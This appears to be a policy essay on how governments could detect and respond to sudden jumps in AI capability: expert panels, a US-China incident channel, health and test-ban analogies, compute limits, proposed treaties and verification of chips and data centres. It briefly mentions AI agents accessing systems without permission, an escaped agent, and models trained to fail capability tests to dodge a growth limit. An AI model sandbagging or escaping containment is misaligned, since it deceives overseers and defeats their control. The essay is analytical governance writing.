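The panels work too slowly to raise alarms and are better suited to establishing facts that rival governments can accept. China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all nominated advisers to the 2026 report, and two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. An Indonesian official has more reason to trust a finding that Indonesia's nominee has reviewed than a statement from an American company or intelligence agency. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, argues in a foreword that a shared understanding of capabilities will build trust.

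This legitimacy has limits. The United States is not on the list of nominating countries, although many of the writers and advisers work there. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the report states that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. A country can also accept all of the report's findings without acting on them.

Publishing updates every three months would reduce the delay, but the panels would still depend on what companies choose to publish. The panels could do more by helping others prepare to issue warnings than by trying to issue them themselves. A panel could recommend in advance which indicators to use, how to measure them, and how large a change would count as a warning. An institute or regulator with access to company data could then apply those criteria within days. The panels' mandates may make this awkward, because choosing a level of change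 that triggers action is close to recommending a policy. Describing what each level of change would mean is easier to defend as science.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, and their new channel is meant to carry warnings quickly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the channel's first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held in the United States in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the session, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

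The White House announced the results on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, and China's State Council published its account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. They describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue" and says "in November 2026".

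The difference in names probably matters little, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But if the two sides disagreed about whether an ordinary model was covered, each could cite its own text.

Both texts leave out the details the channel needs to work. InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. By 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

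Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

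Like the incident rules in the US state laws, these triggers might not cover a model that has just become able to shut down a thousand hospitals but has not attacked any. The gap matters more here because there is no quarterly risk summary to cover what the incident reports leave out. The two governments could add a trigger for capability, such as a model completing a realistic attack on a power grid in a test, but they would have to agree on the test.

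A delay at any stage also delays the whole alert. Triolo points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Saving an hour between governments helps little if the company takes 84 days to tell anybody, as in the Australian Medicare case.

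### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the new dialogue. Exchanging testing methods may be more useful than the alert channel for detecting sudden changes in capability, because it could give both countries comparable measurements before anything goes wrong.

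Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next session of the China-US AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

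By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of a session on 27 November. The session may have taken place in private, or the American side may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, since in its text it asked only for one "by November". The session is best treated as planned but unconfirmed.

The clearest new result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. An oral understanding can still influence behaviour, but officials have little to point to if the other side later remembers it differently.

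Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations makes use of officials who already meet regularly, but it also exposes the talks to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Beijing has itself proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. An incident channel is most valuable during such a dispute, so it would be safer to give its staff standing permission to use it whatever happens in the trade talks.

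### Why governments hold back

A country can lose its lead by warning a rival about a new AI capability. If the United States told China that an American model could now take over a well-defended network, it would reveal that such a model was possible and that America had one. China might respond by copying the approach, trying to steal the model or speeding up its own military programme. In VOA's report on the channel, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, says America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

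A warning can also reveal a weakness. A government that reports an escaped agent admits that a company's containment failed, perhaps before anyone has fixed it. A rival could look for the same flaw. Countries may also hesitate to report an incident if they expect blame or demands for compensation.

Military uses of AI may also discourage countries from sharing warnings. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. A general might want to keep an ability secret for its military advantage, even if a civilian institute would want to warn other countries about it. Bessent likewise called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

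Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold basic figures than it seems. Fist and colleagues think that most frontier companies in both countries already understand the general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing them would probably not change the balance. They make an exception for specific breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. A warning could therefore include a score and leave out the method that produced it, but competitors can infer from a sufficiently surprising score that some method works.

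A government may not believe even an honest warning. A government that is behind might exaggerate a danger to persuade the leader to slow down, and one that is ahead might do so to justify new controls. Suppose the receiving government thinks its rival would send a warning in 80% of quarters with a real transition, and in 20% of quarters without one, by mistake or as a tactic. If it starts with a 2% probability of a transition, a warning raises that only to about 7.5%. One alarm from the detector in the previous section, which went off by mistake in 5% of quarters, raised the same starting probability to 25%.

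On the alert scale, that is the difference between repeating some tests and holding back a release. To close the gap, the sender has to include something the receiver can check, such as the test itself. The receiving government could run the test on its own companies' models and learn whether they were near the same level, without seeing the model that caused the alarm. This would not prove that the sender's result was genuine. A detailed test of a dangerous skill can also help somebody train a model to have it, so for some abilities governments might have to share only the less dangerous parts.

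## International agreements that act on a warning

A government that receives a believable warning about AI from abroad is free to ignore it. An international agreement can require a response, such as telling other countries, sharing data or stopping a training run. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that anyone designing a credible AI pause has to settle what starts it, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Each country would also need a way to check on the others. No agreement of this kind covers AI yet, but older agreements on disease outbreaks and nuclear tests have faced some of the same problems.

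### Reporting an outbreak

The International Health Regulations oblige almost every country to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). National authorities have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. They ask whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report cases of a few diseases, such as smallpox, regardless of the answers.

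As a separate step, the WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. The director-general also issues recommendations, which countries don't have to follow and which lapse after three months unless the WHO extends them.

A low threshold for reporting and a higher one for declaring an emergency would fit the graded alert scale described earlier. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries consider norms for reporting early-warning indicators, which could begin as a promise instead of a treaty. Adapted for AI, the four questions might be whether a model scored far above forecast, whether the new ability could cause serious harm abroad, whether the safeguards are untested against it, and whether others could soon obtain it. For GPT-6 Astra, the answer to two of these questions would probably have been yes on 7 August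 2026, when OpenAI issued its precautionary cyber warning. Under the WHO's deadlines, other countries would have had official notice by 10 August, 24 days before the release.

Those deadlines start only when the government learns of the event. Hospitals and laboratories routinely report to health ministries, but AI companies rarely have to report a new capability to anyone. This lack of reporting also weakens the channel between Washington and Beijing.

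The health rules have also failed in ways that matter for AI. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China replied on 3 January, although the rules require a first reply within 24 hours. The expert committee was divided when it met later that month, and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and many countries responded by restricting travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. A country that reported a dangerous AI model might likewise find its companies' products banned abroad. An agreement could encourage reporting by offering the reporting country help with testing and forbidding members to restrict trade because of the report.

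When a government conceals an outbreak, other countries tend to find out anyway because patients turn up in their hospitals. But an AI model that has just become able to break into power grids can remain on a company's computers without any visible effect.

### Listening for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a monitoring system that gives member states data and leaves each of them to judge whether somebody has tested a nuclear weapon. The plan provides for 337 stations and laboratories, most of which now operate. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna sends the measurements and its own analysis to all member states. A great power would be unlikely to accept a verdict from international officials, but it can compare the shared data with its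 own intelligence.

A good monitoring system can detect an event quickly but take much longer to establish what it was. When North Korea tested a weapon in February 2013, seismic stations located the explosion and member states had the first data within hours. Stations took another 55 days to detect the radioactive xenon that confirmed the explosion was nuclear.

The treaty is still not in force, because nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, including the United States and China. Its monitoring stations already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and would then need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. For AI, this suggests that countries could start sharing measurements years before they agree on a duty to act. A small international centre could collect a few figures, such as the best score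 of any internal model on a common test, and send them to every member.

However, nobody can measure those scores from a distance. Other countries can detect an underground explosion from another continent without the cooperation of the government responsible. A training run uses a great deal of electricity, but it uses the same amount whether the resulting model is ordinary or dangerous. Companies would have to report the scores to governments, which would pass them on, and both might have reasons to adjust them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting can't replace outside verification.

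### A speed limit

An agreement could limit how far AI capabilities may increase in a given period, which is one of the requirements that Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider. They don't propose a number. As an illustration, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a limit of 7 points in any three months would allow twice the current pace. A developer that reached the limit would have to wait before training further.

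Such a limit is attractive because nobody would have to prove that AI caused the acceleration or that a particular ability was dangerous. But normal variation could exceed it. An ordinary quarter adds 3.5 points, and a record at the upper edge of Epoch AI's usual range is about 5 points above the trend, for a total of about 8.5. The parties would need to set a higher limit or require a second measurement before the duty applied.

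A limit would also give companies a reason to want low scores, whereas today they want high ones. They could put off a test, use a poor harness or train a model to fail. Independent evaluators would have to choose the tests and try to get the best performance out of each model.

The parties would also have to decide whose progress to limit. If the limit applied to each company, a company could break it just by catching up to capabilities others already had. If it applied only to the best score in the field, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up, which its government would resist. The index is also an average, so a jump in a single dangerous skill might hardly move it.

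### A halt that doesn't wait

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it is too risky to wait for a signal. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, they argue, and once one exists, governments must control its use as well as further training. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore begins with a halt:

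| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |

The agreement would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. These limits are low compared with the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would need two years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not exceed it any sooner.

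A warning would still have a role in this treaty. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, a technical body could pause a training run or a whole class of runs. Its head could also tighten the compute limits immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run in writing, so either country could prevent one from starting. But each country could also veto the technical body's decisions, so as drafted, a country whose own run had been paused could apparently cancel the pause. A better rule would delay the veto until a short pause had ended.

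A fixed limit on compute also gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. They would therefore ban research into better training methods, though they accept that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea.

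Scher and colleagues believe that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt that might last decades. They base this judgement on the harm that would follow if a danger were missed, not on any warning that has been detected. They acknowledge that the political will is missing, and propose a staged version that starts with openness and confidence-building.

### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a less restrictive deal between the United States and China, called Plan A. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the plan aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

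*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, explains the plan's main steps. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. They would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause capability at about the level of the best human experts and spend up to a decade making AI safe enough to develop further.

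Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no world regulator. Developers would publish nearly everything about how they train models, so a dispute could begin with a research result, long before anyone had built a finished model.

In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, objects that this is not a procedure, and that the point of signing an agreement is to narrow what countries have to fight over. One of the plan's authors replied that openness followed by case-by-case bargaining would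 still be better than the present situation, and invited readers to suggest something better. One improvement would be a default rule that puts a disputed technique on hold for 60 days while governments talk, so that neither side could gain by dragging out the talks during that time.

The deal also has to limit the danger if it fails. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. If Plan A collapsed after several years, both countries would own far more chips than at the start and could race faster than before. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the data centres built since the deal began. The forum post argues that a country could use this power for other purposes. For example, a country that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's new data centres to weaken its rival.

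Plan A's proponents put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives one reason for doubt. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo replies that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

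### Keeping the brake in reserve

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, responded with a report on the idea. In its version of pacing, described earlier, companies that cross a threshold have incentives to move resources to safer work. Progress under this scheme might still be much faster than today, as long as a jump like Claude Mythos Preview did not happen every day.

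Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so for now they recommend only preparation. The United States and China would use their new dialogue to draw up guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to discuss which verification methods each would accept. American companies and government agencies would build test sites and one fully verifiable data centre. Companies from both countries set a small precedent in 2024 when they signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

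The same report also recommends tighter controls on chip exports, which it says could help extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but it would also give China a reason to distrust the talks. The report doesn't fully resolve this tension.

Anthropic similarly expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This position barely constrains the company today, because nobody can yet verify such a pause. It would matter more if every leading company adopted it, since verification would then be the main obstacle left.

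| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Response | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | Two of four conditions met | The country reports; the WHO declares | Notice, then advice | Reports from other sources |
| Test-ban monitoring | Signs of an explosion | Each state | Left to each state | Shared sensors |
| Growth limit | Capability rises too fast | Not specified | Wait or add safeguards | Independent tests |
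| Conditional pause | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Developers slow or stop together | Methods still to be built |
| Standing halt | In force from the start; tightened after warnings | US and China, with a technical body | No large training runs | Chip monitoring and inspectors |
| Plan A | Models reach a shared ceiling | Each government, after bargaining | Hold until both raise the ceiling | Audited data centres, open research |
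| Pacing in reserve | Research automation passes a threshold | National government | Move resources to safer work | Methods under development |

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Frontier training needs thousands of them, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced, according to the United Nations brief. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory. They could also check roughly where a chip is from its replies to coded messages sent from known places. The location check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and copies it elsewhere.

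Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, which could record network traffic or physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer caught half of all violations and the layers failed independently, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. In practice the layers might be less independent, because a government determined to cheat could tamper with the devices and threaten the staff at the same time. Much of the technology is also unbuilt or untested.

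*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. The prospects for verification are best at large data centres. Rodriguez and Cox report the Plan A team's estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology would take one to two years to get ready. A pause that has to begin within weeks of a warning would therefore depend on equipment installed long before the warning.

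Research is much harder to verify than hardware. Scher and colleagues would first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. This check helps enforce a ban on large training runs, but it could miss an acceleration in research, because AI systems doing research are also existing models being run. To distinguish these systems from models serving customers, inspectors would have to see some of the work itself. That raises the risk of leaked secrets, and of mass surveillance if inspectors monitor customers too.

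A better training method can fit in a short document, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they propose to ban. Interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers might therefore reveal a large secret programme, though they would be more likely to miss a small one.

Countries might also hide the chips themselves. Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be located, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second estimate depends on how fast methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, 1.5% of today's chips could, within four years, do what now takes all of them. Because Plan A calls for openness, a hidden project could also copy most of the improvements that everyone else published.

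The reward for cheating on an agreement is greatest when a developer is close to a breakthrough, which is also when a warning matters most. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and that whoever continues during a pause could take the lead. The best reply is that verification only has to make cheating slow enough, and discovery likely enough, that a government prefers to comply. Nobody has tested whether AI verification meets that standard against a determined state.

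### When a warning invites an attack

A country that learns of a rival's breakthrough might try to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that covertly spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They think the threat of it could keep the peace by discouraging states from seeking such power.

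An honest warning could then lead a rival to attack the sender. Suppose the rival thinks that missing a real bid for dominance would be nine times as bad as attacking over a false alarm. Under the decision rule used earlier, it should attack once the probability of a real bid reaches 10%. A single alarm from the detector in that example raises the probability to 25%, so the rival would attack despite a 75% chance that the alarm was false.

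Nuclear deterrence relies on a clearer signal than AI monitoring would provide. As the forum post on Plan A points out, radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see one. The equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts known for disagreeing with one another, so leaders might stay calm during a real danger or panic over a strange test result.

Secrecy is a poor solution, because a rival's spies may find out about the breakthrough without learning what safeguards are in place. It is safer for the country to stop the training run first, then report it and invite inspection of the halted data centre. The rival can then see that waiting carries less risk. An agreement could make this the normal procedure and require other members not to commit sabotage while the run stays stopped. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments clarify in advance whether and how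 they would deter a rival, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. These exercises might at least show officials how easily the other side could misread a warning.

### When a government favours one company

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule for pausing AI research could let a government slow every company except one it favours. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined security concerns. Even when a government's motive is sound, competitors and foreign governments can't tell a security measure from favouritism without a published standard.

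A fixed numerical trigger, with the same tests for every developer, would limit this kind of abuse, but companies can manipulate their results, and the tests can fail to cover dangers nobody foresaw. It would be safer for a published measurement to start a short pause automatically, and for any extension to require a written decision that outside judges could review. If the pause also expires automatically, officials have to justify continuing it, instead of the company having to justify ending it.

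### Brakes or defences

In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The case for his position is that slower progress would certainly delay medical and economic benefits in order to avoid an uncertain danger, and that a rival that cheated could take the lead. These are strong arguments against an immediate halt, but they are weaker against an agreement held in reserve, which would slow nobody until the evidence changed. The Institute for Progress adds that an unprepared government might react to a shock with something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Still, a reserve agreement is useful only if leaders would honour it, and other countries have little reason to expect that from a president who rejects slowing down in principle.

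Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They argue that limits on development would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave everyone dependent on those few being careful. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and failure. For example, software defences protect against attackers regardless of which model the attackers use or where they got it.

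Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be far cheaper than any defence, and that attackers may get a head start even where defenders eventually win. Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the first adopters are attackers, or AI companies using their own models for research. But Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer for the many cases where a defence exists, and an international agreement could make putting that defence in place each member's first duty after a warning. If a model had learned to find flaws in hospital software, for instance, every member might have 30 days to repair its own hospitals' systems. This would work without countries inspecting their rivals' data centres, because the repairs would protect a country's patients even if a rival ignored the agreement.
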